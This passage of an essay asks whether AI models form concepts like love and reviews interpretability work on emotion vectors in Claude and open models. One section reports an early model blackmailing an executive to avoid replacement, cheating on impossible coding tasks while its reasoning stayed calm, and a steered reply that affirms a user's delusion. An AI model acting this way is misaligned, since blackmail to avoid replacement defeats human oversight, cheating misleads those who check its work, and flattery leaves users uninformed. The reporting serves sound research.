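If half of her suitors would stay and she can't tell which, she should refuse them all, and the devoted ones gain nothing from their devotion. If blushes, tears and years of small kindnesses let her judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, she should accept a man who seems devoted. So love benefits a suitor only if it is hard to fake. People have limited control over their faces and voices, but an AI can easily produce affectionate words. It might convince others that it will stay by letting them inspect its program, as Soares suggests, but the program could contain a fixed rule against leaving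 and no affection.

This makes some parts of love more natural than others. Reciprocity is the most natural, followed by loyalty, meaning staying with someone when it is no longer in one's interest. Even a lover's refusal to leave the beloved for someone better makes sense on Frank's account, because a partner who would do so is hard to depend on. The concept of loyalty should also be more common than the motive to be loyal, because the woman needs the concept to choose a suitor, and a disloyal suitor needs it to deceive her.

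The argument doesn't show that the lover's *reason* for staying is a natural concept. A man might stay because he wants his wife to be well for her own sake, because he made a vow, or because he fears disgrace. She may care a great deal which reason he has, but all three protect her against being left. The argument also doesn't cover love that can bring no advantage, such as the love of a widower who makes daily visits to a grave nobody else knows about. Natural selection can explain why parents love children who will never repay them, but that explanation applies only to creatures that have descendants.

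### What AlphaZero learned without human games

The best-studied concepts in a system trained without human examples come from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules but no human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers nevertheless recovered many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations.

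Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations. From a given position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had considered. They then looked for the simplest direction on which the preferred sequence scored at least as high at every step:

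minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the worse sequence. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*, so minimising it removes whatever the concept doesn't need. In an earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried a similar method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer of the network, the directions they found held for 99 per cent of new cases when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, and for 76 per cent when the concept came from a conventional chess engine.

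The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They kept the concept only if they could teach it to that earlier version. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

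Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
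| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness in front of the enemy king so that it can later give up its queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural developing move.

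Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Four players is a small sample, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for stranger moves. A second group studying unrelated AlphaZero puzzles could have helped to test this. The results still suggest that a task can lead very different learners to many of the same concepts, and that experts can learn some of the others from examples. They don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans can't grasp, because the researchers looked only for simple directions and kept only those that another network could learn.

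None of this is evidence about love, because the two players in a chess game have exactly opposed interests and AlphaZero played only against versions of itself. It never had a favour to return or a partner who might leave, so a concept of loyalty would not have improved its play. A more relevant experiment would train agents from scratch in a world where they choose partners, sometimes fall ill and can deceive one another. Researchers could then look for a direction in the agents' activations that separates partners who would stay from those who would leave. If the game-theoretic argument is right, they would find one, but the argument gives much less reason to expect a further direction that separates partners who stay out of concern from those who stay for other reasons.

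### Nine concepts compared

The grades below are judgements based on these arguments, not measurements. A concept is more likely to arise in a learner that has never met people if it gets a "yes" on the first two tests and a "no" on the third.

| Concept | Does it exist without people? | Is it useful to any social agent? | Does its boundary depend on human internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Yes | Only for physics | No |
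| Fear | Yes, in animals | Usually | Partly |
| Reciprocity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friendship | Yes, in a simple form | Usually | Partly |
| Marriage | No | Partly | Little, once we specify the rules |
| Humour | Hardly | Doubtful | Yes |
| Love | Attachment does | Loyalty is | Partly |
| Dignity | Doubtful | Partly | Yes |
| "Easy to understand" | Yes, for other minds | Yes | Yes, if it means easy for people |

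The concept of fear is useful to anyone who has to predict when an animal will run. It would be less useful for predicting machines that responded to every danger only by recalculating. Psychologists still disagree about whether human fear is a natural kind.

Friendship gets a "partly" on the last test because human friendship involves more than preferring familiar company. For example, we tend to think less of a friend who visibly works out whether helping us is worth it, but other agents might find this reassuring.

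Marriage exists only among people, but other agents might well invent public partnerships that are costly to leave.

It is harder to tell whether a non-human learner would form the concept of dignity by itself. Any group whose members remember insults has a use for the idea of social standing. But most people also think a nurse can violate the dignity of an unconscious patient who will never find out, and it is difficult to see why a learner would count that as a violation merely because it had to get along with others.

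"Easy to understand" similarly has a general version and a human version. A teacher of any species can use the general one, but only those who teach humans need the human one.

Love is the most disputable entry because a non-human learner would be more likely to form some parts of it than others. Attachment exists in voles, and loyalty is useful wherever agents can't enforce their agreements. Caring love is less obviously useful, but its basic structure isn't specific to humans, so a learner that had never met us could perhaps form the idea. It would still have to learn from a widow who puts out two cups every morning, and from people like her, whether putting one away would be kind.

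## What language models learn about emotions from human text

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, learn from people's accounts of their lives, including many by widows. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find out in detail which emotion concepts Claude Sonnet 4.5 has formed from these accounts. Several researchers have since repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download and inspect.

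### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, among them "loving", "compassionate", "infatuated" and "hostile". Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's dog that keeps escaping. The researchers told it never to use the word or a direct synonym, so it had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and noticed. In one "loving" story, a father travels to all his daughter's Rubik's cube competitions, carrying her water bottle and lucky sweatshirt.

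The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, mostly using those from about two-thirds of the way through the network. They averaged the activations from the 50th word fragment of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For an emotion *e*, the emotion vector is

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

where *m*ₑ is the average over the 1,200 stories for that emotion and *m* is the average over all the emotions. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the model computes about dogs and fences and leaves what is particular to loving.

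Some of what remained had nothing to do with emotion, so the researchers generated dialogues without emotional content and found the directions in which the activations varied most across them. They removed enough of these directions from every emotion vector to account for half the variance in the dialogues. Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and the loving stories averaged (5, 3) while all stories averaged (4, 1). The vector for "loving" would start as the difference, (1, 2). If the neutral dialogues differed mainly in the first number, removing that direction would leave (0, 2).

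The same arithmetic would produce a vector for any set of stories, even an arbitrary one such as stories about either trees or the moon. A vector corresponds to a concept only if the model also makes the same distinction in new text and uses it.

### How the emotions are arranged

Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions, so fear lies near anxiety and joy near excitement. Sofroniew and colleagues found the two perpendicular axes along which the 171 vectors differ most. They then compared the positions of 45 emotions on these axes with people's ratings of the same emotions from an earlier study. The first axis correlated with valence, or pleasantness, at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. The human ratings therefore account for about 66 per cent of the variation along the first axis and 44 per cent along the second.

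Valence and arousal together account for only about 41 per cent of the differences among the vectors. The remaining differences matter for love, because those two axes alone can't distinguish it from other calm, pleasant emotions.

The researchers did not find this arrangement very surprising and expected that simple word embeddings might show something similar. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for a word, so "love" has the same embedding in a wedding vow and in a tennis score.

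*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested this expectation on a version of Gemma 2 27B, Google's open model, that had not been trained as an assistant. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories to the same design. Hollowell first averaged only each story's word embeddings, which ignores word order and context, and then repeated the analysis with activations from two-thirds of the way through the network.

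| Measure | Embeddings alone | Two-thirds through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.954 | 0.965 |

Similarity here is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The expectation was right about which emotions are neighbours and partly right about valence, but Gemma evidently needs context to infer arousal. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the match appeared only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

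Valence has held up better. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations for valence of up to 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B, two small open models. Hollowell, Reichman and colleagues (2025) also found a few leading emotional dimensions that carried over to other datasets, languages and model families. These resembled valence and dominance (roughly, how much in control someone feels), so the second axis may depend on the method.

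Because this version of Gemma was never trained to act as an assistant, its arrangement of emotions must come from predicting text. But Claude wrote the stories, so the match may partly reflect how Claude writes. As a check, Hollowell ran the vectors over other documents and found that vectors pointing in similar directions tended to be active on the same words, with a correlation of 0.907 between similarity in direction and similarity in activity. This check is weaker than the figure suggests, because two vectors that point almost the same way will be active together on nearly any text.

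Gemma's arrangement of emotions also separates two kinds of love, passion and warmth, much as psychologists do. It groups "loving" with "compassionate" and "hopeful" among the pleasant, low-arousal emotions. "Infatuated" stands apart, with one strong tie, to "aroused" (0.548), and no other above 0.28.

### Emotions that the text does not name

The evidence that the vectors stand for concepts is stronger when the emotion is hard to infer from individual words in the prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose towards dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

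In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants help getting more of the drug. The early layers showed no clear difference between a dose of 1,000 mg and one of 8,000 mg. In the later layers, "terrified" was more active for the larger dose, although the user was cheerful in both cases. These layers reflected a danger that the user had missed, and caring about another person's good requires the ability to recognize such dangers.

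The later layers also handle negation. In the early layers, the vector for an emotion responds similarly whether a user reports feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the response to a report of not feeling it has dropped almost to zero.

The researchers also tried twelve situations that imply an emotion without naming it. In the one meant to suggest "loving", someone married for 30 years still feels grateful every morning to wake up next to their partner, and wants an idea for an anniversary gift. The prompt never calls the marriage loving, so it is a fair test of whether a model has the concept, and the "loving" vector was active. But the vector was active for all twelve situations, including one with a burglar at the door. The researchers had measured it just before the model's reply, and they suggest that it reflected a tendency to answer with empathy. Some of its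 activity on the marriage prompt may therefore have come from that tendency rather than from the marriage described.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated these tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model small enough to run on modest hardware. The intended emotion ranked first among the twelve candidates in 9 of the 12 situations. When Hong varied quantities such as the Tylenol dose, the vectors moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. Hong also used 171 emotions, but at least two of them, "soothed" and "revolted", are not on the original list.

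Researchers often interpret a vector by looking at the passages that activate it most, but Hollowell found that at least 52 per cent of Gemma's emotion vectors were most active on a token, or word fragment, that carries no concept by itself. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the vectors don't merely detect words, but it also means that the exact place where a vector peaks is a poor guide to what it represents.

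### Whether the concepts affect what a model does

A model might represent emotions without using those representations. To test this, researchers use steering, which means adding a vector that represents an emotion to the model's activations as it processes text. They then check whether the model's output changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this on preferences. They asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pair from a list of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They then used the answers to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score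 low (r = −0.74).

They then added emotion vectors to the model's activations as it read half of the activities, with each vector half as large as the average activation. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity that gained 212 points over a formerly equal one about 77 per cent of the time, and one that lost 303 about 15 per cent of the time. Across 35 vectors, those whose activation correlated with higher scores also tended to raise scores when added (r = 0.85).

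The correlations carried over to Llama, where "hostile" again went with low scores (r = −0.71). But steering Llama with "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points on average, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only 3 of the 35 vectors changed scores in the expected direction. Hong thinks pleasant emotions made Llama reject the unsafe and unpleasant activities so strongly that the average fell.

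Hong attributes the tiny effects to Llama's milder preferences, reporting a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But that figure compares the averages of Llama's categories with Claude's individual activities. Llama's individual scores run from roughly 400 to 1,600, a range about half as wide as Claude's, which can't explain effects about fifty times smaller. Hong also steered at one layer, whereas the original study steered at several, and that difference may matter more. For now, the evidence that models represent emotions is considerably stronger than the evidence that these representations influence every model's choices the way a person would expect.

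In Claude, at least, the effects go beyond stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues placed an early version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, while adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so the effect can't depend on pleasantness alone.

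The "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. The tone of a model's text therefore does not reliably show which emotion concepts are shaping it.

### The "loving" vector

Researchers can see what a vector does by calculating which tokens it makes the model more or less likely to write. For "loving", Sofroniew and colleagues found that the five tokens it promoted most were "treas", "loved", a heart symbol, "treasure" and "loving". The five it suppressed most included "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly", which all express doubt. A handful of tokens is weak evidence, especially since the "inspired" vector also suppresses "presumably". In Gemma, Hollowell found a more mixed list, with "goofy", "tenderness" and the Portuguese word for "hearts" at the top and "politely" among the suppressed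 tokens.

The "loving" vector also becomes more active just before Claude replies, whatever the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one an assistant should express. One user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, another is ignoring chest pains, a third complains that the last answer was useless, and a fourth has learned that honey never spoils. In every case, "loving" was substantially more active at the mark that opens the assistant's turn than at the end of the user's message. Across emotions, activity at that mark predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

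So the vector seems more related to speaking lovingly than to recognising that one person loves another. Two other findings fit this interpretation. When the researchers derived separate vectors for the speaker's emotions and the other party's, the story vectors were more similar to the speaker's. And when they steered the model with "loving" and asked how an unspecified man feels, it described a man who was happy and proud of a drawing he had made. The answer reads as if the person describing him is fond of him, but nothing in it suggests that he loves anyone.

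This warmth predates the model's training as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with the version that had only learned to predict text. The later training increased the activity of gloomy and reflective emotions and reduced that of playful and enthusiastic ones, but it largely preserved the overall pattern. The researchers gave both versions a message from a user who has stopped talking to most people because the AI understands them better. "Loving" was highly active in both, but the finished model's reply was surely better for the user. It called the isolation a warning sign, while the earlier version expressed concern but also said it was honoured by the user's trust and hoped to maintain their "special connection".

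### When a loving tone does harm

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "loving" vector becomes active in the sycophantic parts of Claude's replies. In one example, a user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was strongly active while Claude acknowledged the comfort the user found in this, and less active once Claude began to gently explain that brains are good at finding patterns.

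Steering confirmed that the vector affects the behaviour. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting any of them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future and is now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude disagrees politely, explains how coincidences mislead people, and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" vector added at a tenth of the size of the average activation, Claude ends its reply with a yellow heart after telling the user that they may have extraordinary intuition and should not fear their gift.

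The steered reply is warmer but worse for the user, who is left with a delusion and no advice to get help. A friend with caring love for the user would risk disappointing them. With "loving" subtracted, Claude rejected the delusion more bluntly but also dropped the suggestion to talk to someone about the anxiety, so the vector isn't simply a source of flattery. Only the unsteered reply was both truthful and attentive to the user's fear. This is a single example, though the wider trade-off between sycophancy and harshness fits the same pattern.

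The stories may explain why the vector behaves like this. Sofroniew and colleagues print five of the "loving" stories, and no character in them shows love by refusing or contradicting anyone. In one, a man whose wife takes secret phone calls makes her lunch and offers her whatever she needs. In another, a neighbour asks a man to mend a fence, and he leaves one board loose so that the neighbour's dog can keep visiting him. He is tender towards the dog, but he has ignored what its owner wants and perhaps put the dog at risk. If the other 1,195 stories are similar, their average would capture tenderness and approval much better than concern for the loved one's good.

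The model may represent that concern somewhere else. Researchers could look for it with pairs of stories in which a friend is equally warm but tells a hard truth in one and a comforting lie in the other. A direction that separated the two stories, and also picked out the parent who refuses a child a third ice cream, would be a better candidate for caring love than the "loving" vector. The researchers themselves recommend aiming for the emotional profile of a trusted adviser, who can disagree with someone warmly.

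### Passing emotions and lasting love

The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that if Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the vectors will track the sailor's emotions during the story and may return to tracking Claude's own when it ends. The model uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and fictional people.

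The model can still use information about emotions from earlier in a text. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues described two people with different emotions and later referred to one of them as "her". The vector for that woman's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's stayed low. Attention makes this possible by letting a model draw on its earlier processing of any part of the text when that part becomes relevant.

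The researchers also looked for a pattern that would record a speaker's emotion continuously, even when it was irrelevant to the conversation. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it, discuss a neutral topic, write a story or talk about other people. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

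| What the speaker does | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

These scores may not be evidence of a lasting state. When the researchers ran the classifier on ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. If a lasting state exists, they think the model either represents it in a more complicated way than a single direction or holds it only implicitly, in what it can recall through attention.

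In people, by contrast, emotions usually persist for a while. One paper's example is someone who has received devastating news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Love lasts much longer, and it can last without any feeling. A father asleep on a night train still loves his daughter, though he feels nothing for her at that moment. He remains ready to act and feel in certain ways when something concerns her, and would wake at once if she rang.

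The failed search therefore counts more against lasting sadness in a model than against lasting love, since even in people love doesn't seem to require a continuously active state. A model could have a readiness to respond in its fixed connections, together with whatever attention can recall from the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that intuitions about persistence may not suit systems built this way. They leave open whether it matters, practically or philosophically, that a model recalls an emotion each time instead of remaining in it. They also acknowledge that their methods may have missed a persistent state, or representations specific to the assistant.

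But recalling an emotion concept is different from having the father's readiness. His love is for one particular girl and affects what he does for her, while the "loving" vector can be active for anyone in any story. To look for something closer to his love, researchers could set up a conversation in which the widow mentions her husband's death at the start and the model then works on her accounts for several hours. Near the end, the model would come across a payment to a man she met online, which she hasn't asked about. Nothing in the text at that point would call for a tender tone, so a warning would be some evidence that her good still affected what the model did.

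## How models' emotion concepts differ from people's

Most direct comparisons give people and models the same questionnaire and look for differences in the answers. Researchers use this method because they cannot compare a model's emotion vectors with counterparts in a human brain. The brain processes an emotion across many areas, so there is no single pattern to compare.

### Two hundred and seventy situations

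The most detailed comparison for emotions is *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026), a Penn State study. It uses appraisals, which are judgements of a situation on dimensions such as pleasantness, effort or control. The researchers prepared 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, partly with GPT-4o, and had people check them. In each scenario, the reader imagines a recent event and is told which emotion they felt. They answer 17 questions on 11-point scales, such as how fair the cause was and how responsible they felt for it.

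The study's 15 emotions are anger, frustration, contempt, fear, disgust, boredom, sadness, guilt, shame, challenge, surprise, hope, interest, pride and happiness. Love is not on the list, and none of the 15 is a concern for another person's good, so the study is only indirect evidence about love.

The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States and kept the answers of the 41 who passed attention checks and didn't skip too much. That left an average of 3.7 human ratings per scenario. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated every scenario.

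The 17 ratings make each scenario a point in a space with 17 dimensions, and each emotion a cloud of 14 to 25 points. To measure how far apart two clouds are, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. For two clouds of *n* points each, it pairs every point *a*ᵢ in one cloud with a different point *b*ᵢ in the other, choosing the pairing that gives the smallest result for

*W* = √( (1/*n*) Σ ‖*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ‖² )

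Suppose there were only one question, about responsibility, and three guilt scenarios scored 9, 10 and 11 while three fear scenarios scored 2, 3 and 4. The best pairing matches 9 with 2, 10 with 3 and 11 with 4. Each pair differs by 7, so the distance is 7.

The between-emotion distance is the average distance over all 105 pairs of emotions. To calculate the within-emotion distance, the researchers randomly split each emotion's scenarios in half, measured the distance between the halves, and averaged over 30 splits. The within-emotion distance is large if, for example, guilt over a broken vase and guilt over a neglected friend get very different ratings.

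| Measure | People | Models | Models with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-emotion distance | 4.65 | 5.31–5.44 | 5.17–5.31 |
| Within-emotion distance | 3.60 | 2.15–2.80 | 2.96–3.43 |
| Between divided by within | 1.29 | 1.90–2.53 | 1.51–1.80 |
| Emotion recovered from ratings (macro-F1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.52–0.69 |

In people's ratings, two different emotions are only 1.29 times as far apart as two halves of the same emotion. In Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings, they are about 2.5 times as far apart. Most of this difference arises because the models treat all cases of one emotion alike. The two distances are also linked, because the researchers rescaled every appraisal to the same total variance, so different emotions end up further apart when the cases of each emotion are closer together.

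The last row of the table shows how well a simple program could identify the emotion from the 17 ratings. An F1 score is high only if the program finds most of an emotion's scenarios and seldom gives that label to other scenarios. Macro-F1 is the average over the emotions, and guessing would score about 0.07. The program mistook 47 per cent of shame scenarios for guilt when it used people's ratings, and 23 per cent when it used the models'. It mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt with people's ratings, and 17 per cent with the models'.

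### How much of the difference is real

A model gives each scenario one fixed rating, while the human rating is an average of three or four people who disagree. A different few people would have produced a different average, and that variation alone makes the human clouds wider. The researchers therefore added random noise to the models' ratings, matched to the uncertainty in the human averages. The last column of the table gives the results.

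The added noise removes about three-fifths of the average gap in within-emotion distance. For one model, QwQ 32B, the remaining gap was statistically significant in only three of five trials. The gap in recovering emotions shrinks less, with 73 per cent of it remaining. So models still seem to have tidier emotion concepts than people, but the raw figures overstate the difference.

The length of the task probably widened the gap too. Each participant made 510 ratings, and in a pilot the median session took an hour, or about seven seconds per rating, so fatigue may explain some of the untidiness in people's ratings. It can't explain all of it, because when the researchers divided the participants at random into two groups, the groups' average profiles for the emotions correlated at 0.91, and each person's departures from the consensus were fairly stable across different scenarios. The participants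 all lived in one country, and a more varied sample would probably have disagreed more, which would make the models look even tidier by comparison.

Self-report is a harder problem, because people were imagining events and nobody knows how well their answers match what they would feel. One result suggests that people and models may also produce their answers in different ways. The researchers asked both which appraisals best distinguish particular pairs of emotions, then compared the answers with the appraisals that actually distinguished those emotions in the same person's or model's ratings. The correlation for people was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, while for the models it ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. A model may be answering from something like a general account of an emotion such as guilt, which it can also state, while people evidently judge particular cases without using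 such an account.

Naming the emotion also affects the models' ratings. When the researchers left the name out, every model's ratings became less sharply divided, though still more so than people's. Another model read the free-text answers and judged that 47 per cent described a different emotion from the intended one. None of the tested models described any of the contempt scenarios as contempt. Some of the sharp division therefore comes from the name, because a model told that the feeling is contempt rates the scenario as a typical case of contempt, even if it would have called the feeling something else.

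### When the sharp boundaries appear

Asking the models to answer as people of different nationalities left the structure of their ratings almost unchanged. Giving them personalities, such as a very neurotic one, made the ratings more varied, but the personalities that added the most variety also moved the ratings further from what people report.

To find out when the pattern arises, the researchers tested six versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, from different stages of its training. The cases of each emotion were already too alike after pre-training on internet text. The boundaries between emotions were weaker than people's at that stage and sharpened most during mid-training, a later stage that uses more text involving reasoning. Training the model as an assistant had little effect on either, though it made the model's numerical answers more decisive.

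This is evidence against the idea that the assistant's character causes the tidiness. But it comes from one small model, and an early version may give vague ratings because it is bad at questionnaires.

If love followed the same pattern, a model would rate loving situations as too similar. Researchers could test this by adding love as a sixteenth emotion, with scenarios such as holding a newborn, driving a sulking teenager to school at six in the morning, sitting with a dying friend, and helping a daughter pack to emigrate. People would presumably rate these very differently for pleasantness and effort but still call them all love. A model whose concept of love is mostly tenderness, like the "loving" vector, might rate them all as fairly pleasant, and would then be likely to miss the love in a tired, cross father driving his teenager to school.

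### Boundaries without typical cases

A similar pattern may hold for concepts unrelated to feeling. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by the models' internal representations and measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55.

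The models did much worse on typicality. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" than "penguin" was in each model. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

This matters for love because, as Fehr found, people treat some features and examples of love as much more central than others. A model could reliably sort love from hatred and still fail to rank a long friendship above a week's infatuation as an example of love. But the test may underestimate the models because it measured distances between representations of words. When a model is asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird, its answer can depend on far more than those distances.

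Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Their efficiency score adds the information needed to identify an item's group to the spread of items within each group, and a lower score is better. But they calculated the spread from the models' own representations and formed the models' groups with a method designed to keep that spread small, which put human categories at a disadvantage. The weak typicality results are better evidence of lost nuance than the efficiency score.

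### What a learner without a body misses

Language models might also differ from people because they have no bodies. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words in the same way people had in two earlier studies. The ratings covered emotion, how easy it is to picture what each word refers to, and how much people experience it through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body.

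When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated how pleasant or unpleasant words are, each model's ratings correlated with people's at above 0.9. For how much an action involves the foot or leg, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. The median correlation across all the sensory and motor dimensions was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4, compared with 0.64 and 0.77 across the other dimensions.

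GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, had learned from images as well as text. Its correlation with people on visual experience was 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Of the 18 dimensions, it improved most on those most closely related to vision. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that visual training helped, but they acknowledge that little is publicly known about how else the two models differ.

Both models are several generations old, but newer models show a similar gap. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments on 21 newer models, in which people had originally listed the properties of concepts, and found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground abstract concepts. It also cites research finding that emotion concepts depend more than other abstract concepts on interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body. For example, a person describing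 fear may mention a tight chest or a dry mouth.

In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) looked for such a difference in judgements of beauty. In an earlier study, more than 500 people had rated the beauty of images from a set of 347 and reported their emotions and bodily sensations. Abe and colleagues put comparable questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

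The models gave higher beauty ratings than people, by about 1.3 points on a nine-point scale, but mostly connected beauty with the same emotions, such as joy and admiration. Their answers about the body were quite different. People reported more sensation in the upper abdomen when they found an image beautiful, with no significant relationship for any other part of the body. Most of the models showed no such relationship for the upper abdomen and instead reported less sensation in the hands and feet for more beautiful images.

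It isn't clear what this shows about the models' concepts. The models gave a number for each of seven body parts, while people had reported their sensations by a different method. A model also has no body, and so no bodily sensations to report, so it must be guessing. It might do better if researchers asked it to predict what people would say.

Xu's results also suggest that models can learn much about interoception from text and images. On that dimension, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training a model on some human ratings of sensory and motor experience substantially improved its ratings of other words. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that people, too, learn some concepts from language alone. People blind from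 birth, for example, understand colours in many of the same ways as sighted people.

Lacking a body seems to make some features of concepts harder, but not impossible, to learn. How much this matters for love depends on the kind of love. Passion involves a racing heart and a desire for someone's physical presence, so a learner that has only read about these may well represent passion differently from people. Caring love depends more on knowing what is good for someone. Having a body helps with this, because anyone who has been cold can guess that an old man sitting by an open window would like a blanket, but a model can also learn this from what people write about draughts.

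### How warmly people express themselves

People also learn from those around them how much of an emotion to show. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants from an earlier study, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The researchers distinguish engaging emotions, which bind people together, from disengaging ones, which express a person's individuality. Their positive engaging emotions are friendly feelings and closeness to others, which are the nearest to love in any of these comparisons. Their positive disengaging emotions are pride and self-esteem.

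When positive and negative emotions were combined, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while European Americans did the reverse. All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly when answering as members of either group. The study's table lists guilt as disengaging and anger as engaging, the opposite of its text, probably by mistake. The results for positive emotions don't depend on this classification. Both groups of people expressed closeness and friendliness more strongly than pride and self-esteem, and the gap was wider for Latin Americans. In five of the six models' answers, the gap was wider for European Americans.

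The models' answers also varied far less than people's, even though the researchers asked each question 190 times. Asking in English instead of Spanish improved most models' answers for Latin Americans, so some of the errors came from the language of the question rather than a lack of knowledge about the culture.

Several of these models were small or dated, and the study was about how strongly people show emotions, not what they take the emotions to be. But the findings still matter for an AI that advises people. Suppose a man from a reserved family asks how to tell his father that he is grateful. A model that overestimates how openly such families express closeness might draft a letter that embarrasses them both, when he could have expressed his gratitude by offering to repair the gutters.

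### Whether agreement among models shows that a concept is natural

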